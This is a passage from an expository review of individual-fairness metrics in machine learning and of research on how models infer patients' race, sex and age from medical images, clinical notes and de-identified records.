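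The strength of this guarantee depends on the collection. Suppose it contains only comparisons between whole racial groups, and one group has lower credit scores on average. A lender could then treat qualified members of that group worse than unqualified members of the other and still satisfy the guarantee. Kim and colleagues therefore use a huge collection of overlapping sets, such as every set that a short decision tree can pick out. The number of expert answers required grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only about doubles it.

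This gives individuals some protection when a set consists mostly of similar pairs. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.01, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.03, so treatment can differ by 0.3 or more in at most a tenth of the pairs. This limit is loose and applies only to sets common enough to appear regularly in the sample.

### Asking people who is similar

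Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, studied how to get the distances from a person, whom she calls a "human fairness arbiter". The arbiter knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise similar people without having to state a rule. Few people are used to saying that two applicants are 0.35 apart, let alone doing so consistently a thousand times. Ilvento expects it to be much easier to say whether applicant *a* is closer to *b* or to *c*, so her method relies mainly on such comparisons:

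1. Choose one applicant, *r*, as a reference point.
2. Use comparisons to sort the other applicants by their distance from *r*.
3. Ask for the numerical distances from *r* to the nearest and furthest applicants on the list. If these differ by more than a set tolerance, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone on the list the same distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants as the difference between their distances from *r*.

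If *x* is 0.5 from *r* and *y* is 0.2 from *r*, the estimated distance between *x* and *y* is 0.3. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is at least 0.3, so the method never exaggerates a distance by more than the tolerance. Exaggerated distances let a lender treat similar people differently, whereas underestimates only make the rule stricter. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, but sorting the applicants takes roughly 10,000 comparisons and far fewer numerical answers.

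Two applicants at the same distance from *r* get an estimate of 0, although they may be up to twice that distance apart. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference applicants and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. To cover people the arbiter has never seen, she assumes a program can learn to predict whether someone is within a given distance of a reference applicant.

Her main results also assume one arbiter, or several who all agree, whose answers are consistent and do not change. A relaxed version allows limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. In both versions, the proofs show only that the metric reflects the arbiter's opinions. If the arbiter thinks that postcode matters, the metric still allows the 60-point gap.

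Some researchers avoid numerical distances. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks experts only which people are equally deserving, because judging how similar two people are is "difficult, if not impossible". In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues let people say that a classifier must treat two individuals alike, that it must treat one at least as well as the other, or that neither constraint applies. The answers need not be consistent. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations below a chosen limit. Jung and colleagues proved that the classifier's accuracy and its compliance with people's judgements both carry over to new cases.

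They tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using the COMPAS records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should receive the same prediction. The records gave sex, age, race and criminal history, but not whether the person was arrested again.

The students' views differed widely. Without any constraints, the model had an error rate of 32 percent. For some students, a slight increase in error greatly reduced unfairness, but for others, only a model that did no better than guessing could fully meet their constraints. Even among students who set about 16 constraints each, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points at the same tolerance. Jung and colleagues then pooled all 1,432 constraints and found that roughly a quarter accounted for all the conflict with accuracy.

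The students had no personal stake in COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to set policy. Still, Ilvento's main results require a panel of arbiters to agree on everything, which is doubtful given how widely this small group disagreed.

### Learning a metric from data

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree. Their methods represent each person or word as a list of numbers and learn which differences between the lists to ignore.

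The FACE method starts with groups whose members ought to count as comparable. It finds the directions in which the members differ most and leaves them out when measuring distance. Given groups of equally able applicants from different postcodes, FACE should ignore postcode, and the distance in the earlier example would fall from 0.6 to about 0. EXPLORE fits a distance metric to predict which pairs people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It handles inconsistent judgements better than FACE, which makes better use of accurately chosen groups.

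FACE assumes that irrelevant differences dominate within each group. If the applicants in a group also differ in ability, FACE may also remove part of ability, and collecting more data will not correct the error. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that this lasting error is at most 1/(*R* − 1), where *R* is the ratio of irrelevant variation to all other variation. This limit is 0.1 when *R* is 11, but it rises to 1, which is too high to guarantee anything, when *R* is 2.

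They tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, using 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as comparable items. Ordinary distances showed seven unwanted associations. For example, European American names were more strongly linked to pleasant words than African American names were. FACE, in its strongest setting, and EXPLORE each made five of the seven statistically insignificant, while keeping harmless associations such as the one between flowers and pleasant words. Neither method removed the association of maths with male terms and the arts with female terms.

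In a second test, on the Adult income data, Mukherjee and colleagues combined EXPLORE with a method for training fair classifiers. Changing gender and race left predictions the same for 99.3 percent of people, compared with 86.5 percent for an ordinary model. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two income classes, fell from 82.9 to 78.9 percent. However, they had labelled a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income class, and any two people in different classes as not comparable. If an employer underpays a woman, this labelling can separate her from equally able men who earn more, so the metric can reproduce the discrimination it is meant to prevent.

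More recent work has refined these methods. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a metric from comparisons like Ilvento's, using a standard statistical model of how people choose between options. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with network data in which similarity is known for only some pairs.

Fairness research has so far used language models for tasks other than judging how similar two people are. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) instructs a model to give similar medical exam questions similar scores, and measures similarity from the text of the questions. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses a language model to compare long answers, so it measures how similar the treatment is.

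None of these papers reports a lender, employer or court using a learned or elicited metric for real decisions. The 2026 paper on Bradley-Terry models says that finding a suitable metric has long been a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) still cites the 2020 versions of work by Ilvento and by Mukherjee and colleagues as its examples of how to specify a metric.

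### Is treating similar people alike enough?

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) argues that even a metric everybody accepted would not guarantee fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, but those who could have succeeded there can rightly complain. The makers of a program that predicts reoffending could raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between defendants' scores would not change, so the program would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) proves that predicted scores can be manipulated despite the condition, and argues that the condition provides very little protection under some metrics.

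A defender can reply that these cases are unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues recall a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues also hold, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, that fairness should be a matter of comparison. On that view, rejecting everyone would not be a question of fairness.

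Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called the college unfair would be using the word correctly. The disagreement is partly about what "unfair" means, but his practical point holds under either meaning. An organisation can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still wrong everyone it judges, so the condition cannot be the only check.

Fleisher also argues that measures of similarity depend on moral judgements. He imagines one university whose software favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed, and another that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each can construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Only a prior moral judgement about when race may count can distinguish the two cases, so using the Lipschitz condition to define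 fairness is circular.

Fleisher accepts that a metric can be useful for collecting moral judgements and checking whether a classifier respects them. Dwork and colleagues can accept this limited role, since they leave the metric to public agreement. People could at least see from a published metric what they disagree about. But metrics designed for other purposes may lack the necessary moral judgements. Dwork and colleagues suggested starting from AALIM, a project that helps cardiologists find patients similar to the one they are treating. Fleisher doubts that its measure of medical similarity would include judgements about fairness.

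Learning the metric from human judges can also build in biases that the judges share. Suppose each judge's estimate of a distance is off by a random amount, typically 0.2. Averaging 100 independent judges reduces the typical error to 0.02. But if all the judges also place applicants from one group 0.2 too far from everyone else, the average distance will still be 0.2 too high. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases, but Fleisher points out that people can be biased without knowing it. He recommends also checking results by group, because this can reveal a pattern that the judges missed.

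Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. In his example, an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot choose. Fleisher reasons that Bridget must be as far from Alice, the ideal applicant, as Claire was before the retake, and also as far as Claire is now. But the higher score has moved Claire closer to Alice, so no set of distances can satisfy all three requirements.

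Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, but a ranking would not show how large the differences are, so it would constrain decisions less. He thinks checks on group averages avoid the problem, since they require only knowing who belongs to which group. His argument rules out a metric that exactly represents the committee's values, but an approximate one may be enough for the Lipschitz condition, which only sets upper limits on differences in treatment. The committee could place Bridget within 0.05 of Claire both before and after the retake, which would keep their chances of admission within 5 percentage points of each other without deciding who is the better applicant.

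## How well can race, sex and age be read from medical images?

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary image-recognition models can predict a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, often with an AUC above 0.9. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could tell race from a chest X-ray. A hospital therefore may not be able to hide race from a diagnostic program by deleting it from the patient's file.

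Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they distinguish it from genetic ancestry. Their models classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and groups such as Native Americans because they were too small to analyse.

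Most of their evidence comes from three collections of chest X-rays, which together hold about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and the third from Emory University in Atlanta. For each collection, they trained neural networks to predict race, then tested them on other patients from the same collection (an internal test) and on patients from a different one (an external test).

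In the main internal tests on chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying each racial group was between 0.97 and 0.99, and in the external tests it was between 0.91 and 0.98. For example, a model trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients at Stanford and 0.98 at Emory. Its lowest AUC, 0.91, was for Asian patients at Emory, who made up less than 4 percent of the patients there.

The AUC was somewhat lower for other kinds of scan. For chest CT, it was 0.96 internally, and 0.87 and 0.90 in two small external collections, one of which had only 23 Black patients. It was 0.81 for mammograms, with no external test, and around 0.9 for X-rays of hands and necks.

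A model with a high AUC can still be unreliable at identifying members of a small group. In CheXpert, about 7 percent of the patients in the three racial groups are Black. If a model flagged 90 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of the others, about six in ten of the people it flagged would not be Black.

### The search for an explanation

If the models worked by recognising some familiar fact about a patient, such as build, that fact alone should predict race about as well as the image does. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tried to predict race from such facts without any image, and also from images with some of the information removed:

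| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Complete chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

The models could still predict race among patients with similar body-mass index, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients.

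Bone density was a plausible clue to race, because earlier studies had found denser bones on average in Black patients than in White patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues capped brightness at 60 percent. The AUC hardly changed, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

They then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models could still predict race after a good deal of either kind of filtering, and they predicted it well even from high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than guessing. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

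The information is spread across the image, much as Dwork and colleagues feared it would be across online data. When Gichoya and colleagues divided each image into nine squares, removing any one of them made little difference, and in most cases a single square was nearly as good as the whole image. The lungs alone gave worse results than the rest of the image alone, and using both gave the best results.

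Gichoya and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models do not depend on proxies for race. Their tests support only the narrower conclusion that no proxy they measured is sufficient. The disease labels are a short list of findings that software extracted from radiologists' reports. An X-ray also shows the severity of disease, old injuries, and any tubes or devices doctors have inserted. Disease could therefore reveal more about race through the image than through the labels. In their discussion, Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

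One of their own results suggests that disease matters. When they trained a model on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was 0.75, well below the 0.97 they reported for the unbalanced data. They list the lower figure in a table but do not discuss it in the main text. It is hard to interpret, because researchers usually balance a dataset by discarding records, and a smaller training set can also lower the AUC.

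### Lower figures from other chest X-ray studies

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had earlier found a much lower AUC of 0.66 for predicting whether a patient was Black. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Age alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61 in this group, so they suspected that the model was picking up a correlation between race and other attributes.

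The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. Only 9 percent of the patients were Black and a fifth of the data was used for testing, so the test set held about 23 Black patients.

Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the conflict. Jabbour and colleagues adapted models already trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to the new patients, which may have reduced performance. Another likely reason is that Jabbour and colleagues trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, compared with about 32,000 from MIMIC-CXR alone in the later study. Their models also predicted age less well in the small dataset (AUC 0.72) than in MIMIC-CXR (0.90) or CheXpert (0.95). In addition, all 1,296 patients were seriously ill, so differences in how sick they were would have provided fewer clues to race.

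In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from the network's internal representation of each X-ray. The classifier reached AUCs of 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. These figures measure encoding, the presence of an attribute in a model's internal representation, rather than how well race can be predicted from the X-ray itself. A network trained to recognise disease may discard much of the information about race in an image, so a network trained to predict race could still have a high AUC.

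### Tissue slides from 25 organs

The largest study so far, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The slides covered 25 organs and came from ordinary diagnostic work.

A slide image is too large for a network to process whole, so Chen and colleagues cut each one into small tiles. An existing model trained on pathology images converted every tile into a list of 384 numbers. A second network learned which tiles to weight most heavily and predicted one attribute for the whole case. Chen and colleagues trained separate networks for each of 69 combinations of organ and attribute. They did not predict sex from breast tissue or from organs such as the ovary and prostate. Age had six groups and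 race had five categories, including "Hispanic or Latino" and "Other". The AUC for age and race is the average of the AUCs for distinguishing each category from all the others.

| | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC across organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Highest | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.793 (skin) |
| Lowest | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.526 (pancreas) |
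| Mean after balancing the categories | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |

Results varied widely between organs. Sex was almost as easy to predict from the colon and rectum (0.965) as from the stomach, while predictions of race from the pancreas were close to chance. Results for race also varied by category, which the mean does not show. Predictions were generally better for Black and White patients and near chance for those categorized as "Other".

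Chen and colleagues tested two simple explanations. One was that the networks had relied on the unequal sizes of the groups. When they retrained the networks with every category appearing equally often, the mean AUC fell only slightly. The drop was most consistent for race, appearing in all 25 organs.

The other explanation was diagnosis. Among breast specimens, for example, women aged 20 to 34 accounted for 30 percent of the cases in a cluster of fibroadenomas, a type of benign lump, but only 10 percent of all breast cases. A network that recognised fibroadenomas could therefore guess that a patient was young. To test whether diagnosis explained the results, Chen and colleagues used software to group cases with similarly worded diagnoses and calculated the AUC within each group. On average, the AUC was lower within groups by 0.010 for sex, 0.022 for age and 0.012 for race.

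They also retrained the networks on small sets of cases that shared a similar diagnosis but differed in the attribute. The mean AUC fell to 0.697 for sex, 0.653 for age and 0.594 for race. A control with randomly composed sets gave nearly the same results, 0.702 for sex and 0.607 for race, so most of the fall came from the new training procedure. Matching the diagnoses lowered the AUC by only 0.005 for sex, 0.017 for age and 0.013 for race. Some combinations stayed well above chance even with matched diagnoses, including sex in stomach images (0.865), age in breast images (0.816) and race in skin images (0.728).

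Chen and colleagues do not say what causes these remaining signals, but they offer hypotheses that they found by using a language model to search the literature. Men and women may differ in the types of stomach cancer they get, and in how the stomach lining responds to infection. The milk-producing lobules of the breast shrink with age. Skin differs in melanin, but doctors may also take biopsies from different parts of the body, or for different reasons, depending on the patient's race. The written diagnoses were too broad to rule out such differences in sampling or in patients' medical histories.

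Chen and colleagues do not claim that diagnostic models use demographic information, which would have to be tested separately. All the slides came from one health system, so nobody yet knows how well the results hold elsewhere. Age may also have looked easier to predict than it is, because they split the data by case for age but by patient for the other attributes, so the same person's tissue could appear in both training and testing.

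### Models compared with radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, gave the same 480 chest X-rays to a model and to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The researchers chose the images from MIMIC-CXR so that each sex, age group and racial group appeared equally often. The radiologists saw only the images and picked a sex, an age group and a race for each one.

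The model, CheXzero, was trained on X-rays and their medical reports without demographic labels. Yang and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation. The AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. Its classifier was trained on labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no practice at the task and no feedback. They also had to give a single answer per image, which usually produces a lower AUC than a graded score, because a graded score can separate confident guesses from doubtful ones. In a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues used text prompts to get demographic predictions from CheXzero without training a classifier. The AUCs were lower but still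 better than chance for most groups.

Three people are too few to establish the limits of human ability, and nobody has shown whether radiologists could learn to recognise race with training. But the result suggests that a hospital cannot rely on its staff to notice when an image reveals a patient's race.

### Anatomy, illness and image acquisition

Anatomy convincingly explains how models can predict sex and age from medical images. Jabbour and colleagues predicted sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 in three datasets. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. For older patients, similar maps highlighted bones and joints, which suggests that the model was using bone density. Sex and age both have well-known effects on the body, though radiologists seldom need to estimate them.

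Radiologists know of no comparable marker of race on an X-ray, so researchers have looked at differences in illness and in how staff take and process the images as possible explanations.

A patient's condition affects how staff take the X-ray. In the standard view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. If the patient cannot stand, staff put the plate behind the patient's back and the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) points out that the view therefore indicates how healthy the patient is. If one racial group tends to be sicker when X-rayed, the view will also carry some information about race.

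William Lotter investigated this kind of clue in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. Sutariya and Petersen summarise the result as showing that technical settings, such as the view, contribute a lot to a model's ability to detect race, so they used only frontal images in their own experiments.

A model could not predict a patient's group well from a single clue of this kind, but it could by combining many weak proxies, as in the earlier example of magazines and stores. If each clue were present in 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, a model using 42 independent clues would have an AUC of about 0.97, close to the figures Gichoya and colleagues reported.

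Gichoya and colleagues had considered image acquisition and thought it an unlikely explanation. Their models worked at other hospitals, and also when trained on images from one type of machine or one hospital location. They add that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same process, presumably regardless of race. These arguments are evidence against quirks of one hospital or machine, but they are weaker against clues that depend on the patient's condition. Staff everywhere use the front-to-back view for people who cannot stand, so if the same group is sicker at several hospitals, that clue will work at all of them.

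Some information about race seems to lie in an image's overall distribution of brightness. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) examined whether models could use a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which discards all the shapes in the image. Sutariya and Petersen report that race was identifiable from these counts alone. This fits the finding that even a 4 by 4 grid of pixels contains some information about race. The cause is still unclear from these results, because shades of grey depend on both the body's tissues and the machine's exposure and contrast settings.

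### Confounding in heart ultrasound

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested how other patient characteristics affect these predictions. They used echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from Stanford and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. A model trained at Stanford predicted sex at Cedars-Sinai with an AUC of 0.85, and its age estimates were off by about nine years on average. For race, its AUC was only 0.63 to 0.71.

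They then varied the relationship between race and sex in the training data. At one extreme, half of the white patients and half of the non-white patients were male. At the other, all the white patients were male and all the non-white patients were female. The AUC for race was 0.57 when the sexes were balanced and rose to about 0.84 as the imbalance became complete. Varying age in the same way had a similar effect. In the reverse experiment, the models predicted sex and age about equally well however unevenly race was distributed.

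In an extreme case, a model can score well at identifying race just by recognising sex, if the two are correlated in the data. It would do no better than chance on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Duffy and colleagues conclude that much of a model's apparent ability to recognise race could come from such confounders, other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups.

The experiment shows that confounding can produce a high AUC for race, but real imbalances in sex are much smaller than those in the experiment. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5 percent of white patients and 54.1 percent of Black patients were male, so sex alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. A list of each patient's other conditions, such as diabetes and kidney disease, separated white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the models trained on Cedars-Sinai videos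 did. Confounding could therefore account for most of the models' modest ability to predict race from echocardiograms. Duffy and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to X-rays, where AUCs for race are far higher.

### Asking software to describe the differences

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, looked for the clues in X-rays directly. Their system, RadDiff, compares two large sets of medical images and describes in words how they differ. It drafts possible differences from small samples, ranks them by how well they separate the full sets, and repeats the process with closer views of the relevant areas.

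Shen and colleagues first trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. They then gave RadDiff the images that the classifier had labelled White or Asian with more than 95 percent confidence.

Many of the differences concerned medical care. The White set more often showed implanted drug-delivery ports with their tips at a particular point near the heart, and breathing tubes at a particular position in the windpipe. It also showed more abnormalities, such as large hernias and fluid around the lungs. Seven of the ten highest-ranked descriptions of the Asian set emphasised normal findings, compared with none for the White set. Shen and colleagues infer that models recognise race in medical images largely through non-biological confounders.

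This goes further than their evidence, because they compared only two racial groups and only the images the classifier was most confident about. A difference between the two sets may accompany the classifier's predictions without influencing them. RadDiff also makes mistakes. In a benchmark with known differences, its top answer was correct for 47 percent of the image sets. Some of the differences it found, such as hernias and overexpanded lungs, are part of the patient's body, whatever their cause. Still, the analysis identifies clues, such as the position of a tube, that the simple tests of body-mass index and disease labels would miss.

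Together with Lotter's work, this makes it likely that illness and image acquisition explain part of models' performance on chest X-rays. Neither study explains the full AUC of 0.97, and an undiscovered anatomical difference could also contribute.

### Retinal images

Some of the earliest results came from images of the retina, at the back of the eye. Gichoya and colleagues cite studies, including one by Poplin and others (2018), that used these images to predict sex, age and markers of heart health, such as high blood pressure and smoking. *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI could predict racial identity from black-and-white maps of the retina's blood vessels. These maps leave out the retina's colour, which would otherwise be the obvious clue.

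Colour photographs of the retina show its pigmentation, a known physical correlate of race. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, measured this pigmentation in photographs from 44,320 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their software masked the blood vessels and the optic nerve, averaged the colour of what remained, and converted it into a single pigmentation score. The score was associated with 20 places in the genome, 17 of which other researchers had already linked to hair, skin or eye colour.

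The average score differed strongly between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. When Rajesh and colleagues divided the range of scores into five bands, every ethnic group had members in every band, except that no Chinese participants fell in the least pigmented one. A model could therefore use pigmentation to help guess ethnicity, but a person's ethnicity is a poor substitute for measuring the pigment. Rajesh and colleagues propose using the score to check that the images used to train eye-disease software cover the full range of pigmentation.

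### What a race AUC shows about biology

An AUC of 0.97 for race means that images from people who identify with different racial groups differ in some consistent way. It does not show whether the difference comes from genes, living conditions, illness, medical treatment or the X-ray machine. A difference in the body may not be inherited, since poverty and poor access to care also affect the body.

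A high AUC also does not require a large difference between the groups on any single clue. In the example of 42 clues, each clue is present in 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, so the groups are mostly alike on each one. The model separates them well only because it combines all the clues. Gichoya and colleagues cite the finding that genetic variation is greater within races than between them, and an AUC of 0.97 is compatible with that.

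The people who built the dataset chose the categories. Chen and colleagues counted "Hispanic or Latino" as a race, while Gichoya and colleagues left Hispanic patients out. A model learns whatever distinguishes the categories it is trained on, so its success cannot show that those categories are natural divisions. Duffy and colleagues warn that careless reporting of such results could spread the "dangerous and false message" that race reflects distinct biological features.

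The same method works for categories that are plainly social. Jabbour and colleagues predicted from chest X-rays whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The AUC was 0.70, slightly higher than their figure for race. Age alone predicted insurance equally well, so the model had probably learned to recognise age.

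## How well can race, sex and age be inferred from notes, signals and other records?

Simple models can use nurses' notes to distinguish Black patients from White patients, even after researchers delete every word that states a patient's race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, reported AUCs of 0.83 at a Boston hospital and 0.78 at one in New York. These are lower than the best figures for chest X-rays, but notes have the advantage that researchers can look up which words revealed a patient's race.

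### Nursing notes from Boston and New York

Adam and colleagues used about 669,000 notes on 28,032 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They included only patients who described themselves as Black or White. About 10 percent of the Boston patients and 20 percent of the New York patients were Black.

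To find the racial terms, the researchers trained a model to predict race from the notes and read through the words it relied on most. They then deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". They also deleted area codes, hospital names and place names such as Harlem and Jamaica from the New York notes, because these had worked as proxies for race.

The best model combined two methods that count how often each word appears in a patient's notes and ignore word order. Adding two-word phrases did not improve it. The researchers tested it on ten random splits of the data, each time training on 70 percent of the patients and testing on the rest. The AUC stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup they checked. For example, the word "obese" was associated with Black patients, but even among obese patients in Boston the AUC was 0.77.

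An earlier attempt to distinguish White patients from all others using Boston notes reached an AUC of only 0.62. Adam and colleagues attribute the low score to grouping all other patients together. This is plausible because a word that is common in notes on Black patients may be rare in notes on Asian patients, so combining the two groups makes the word a weaker predictor.

### The words that revealed race

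The most predictive words at the two hospitals were of several kinds:

| Kind of word | Pointed to Black patients | Pointed to White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), pale, ruddy, rash |
| Family | members (as in "family members") | husband, spouse |
| Religion and origin | baptist, bible | kosher, hebrew, russian |
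| Judgement | difficult, demanding | loving and caring |

Some of these words reflect real differences in health. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients, and leaving them out of a note would make it a worse medical record. "Mongolian" was the strongest clue that a patient in Boston was Black. It probably comes from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a bluish birthmark that is more common in babies with darker skin.

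The words that pointed to White patients are more worrying, because bruising, redness and paleness occur in people of every race and nurses should record them for everyone. If nurses record these signs less often for Black patients, they may be missing them on darker skin. Adam and colleagues say they cannot establish this from their data. But a missed sign could do harm, because many intensive-care patients cannot move and are at risk of skin damage.

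Differences in marriage rates explain only part of the pattern in family words. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64 percent of White patients and 50 percent of Black patients. They used the phrase "family members" for 14 percent of White patients and 22 percent of Black patients.

"Difficult" can be innocent, since nurses call a patient a "difficult stick" when it is hard to get a needle into a vein. That phrase appeared in the notes of 2.4 percent of Black patients and 1.1 percent of White patients. "Demanding" is harder to explain clinically. In New York it appeared for 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of White patients. Adam and colleagues also trained a language model, SciBERT, on the Boston notes. In one test, they added a sentence from another note that included the words "loving and caring" to a passage about a Black patient, and SciBERT's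 prediction of the patient's race changed from Black to White.

Most of these clues are very weak on their own. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9 percent of Black patients and 24.9 percent of White patients, so a rule that guessed "Black" whenever the word appeared would have an AUC of only 0.515. The model did much better because it combined thousands of words. Removing the common skin words from the Boston notes lowered its AUC from 0.83 to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73, which still left about 70 percent of the model's advantage over guessing.

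### The physicians' guesses

Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes from Boston, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 70 percent for White patients and 37 percent for Black patients, probably because they tended to guess White. They described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. For the 43 answers where they reported having "some idea" of the patient's race, they were right only 40 percent of the time.

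This does not show that the model would have outperformed the physicians on the same notes. Adam and colleagues chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two on which it was unsure, so the model was also right about half the time on these notes. The notes it misclassified may have contained misleading clues, such as a mention of bruising on a Black patient, that would also lead a physician to the wrong answer. A fair comparison would need a random sample of notes.

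The physicians' lack of confidence is better evidence that a hospital could not count on its staff to notice when a note reveals race. The same is true of X-rays.

### De-identified notes and newer language models

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested the usual American method of preparing medical notes for sharing. Under the "Safe Harbor" rule of the health-privacy law HIPAA, a hospital can treat notes as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates of birth and ZIP codes. The researchers ran a standard de-identification program on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict facts about each patient, but not race.

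BERT identified the patient's sex with more than 99.7 percent accuracy. This probably required little inference, because sex is not one of the 18 identifiers removed in de-identification, and pronouns such as "she" can remain in the notes.

The results for the patient's home borough, such as Brooklyn or Queens, say more about hidden clues:

| Information given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
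| Complete note | 0.83 |
| De-identified note | 0.78 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.59 |

De-identification removed only about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, inferring where patients live also gives a model some information about their race.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to identify individual patients and succeeded with very few, although the model could infer attributes of most of them. They searched a list of patients using the predicted sex, borough, local income, insurance type and date of the note, and picked one of the matches at random. At best, this found the right person 0.34 percent of the time, or for about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test. That is 37 times the best rate for somebody who guessed the most common value of each attribute. They assumed that the attacker had a complete list of patients, which makes the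 search easier, but they ignored every other detail in the notes that could narrow it.

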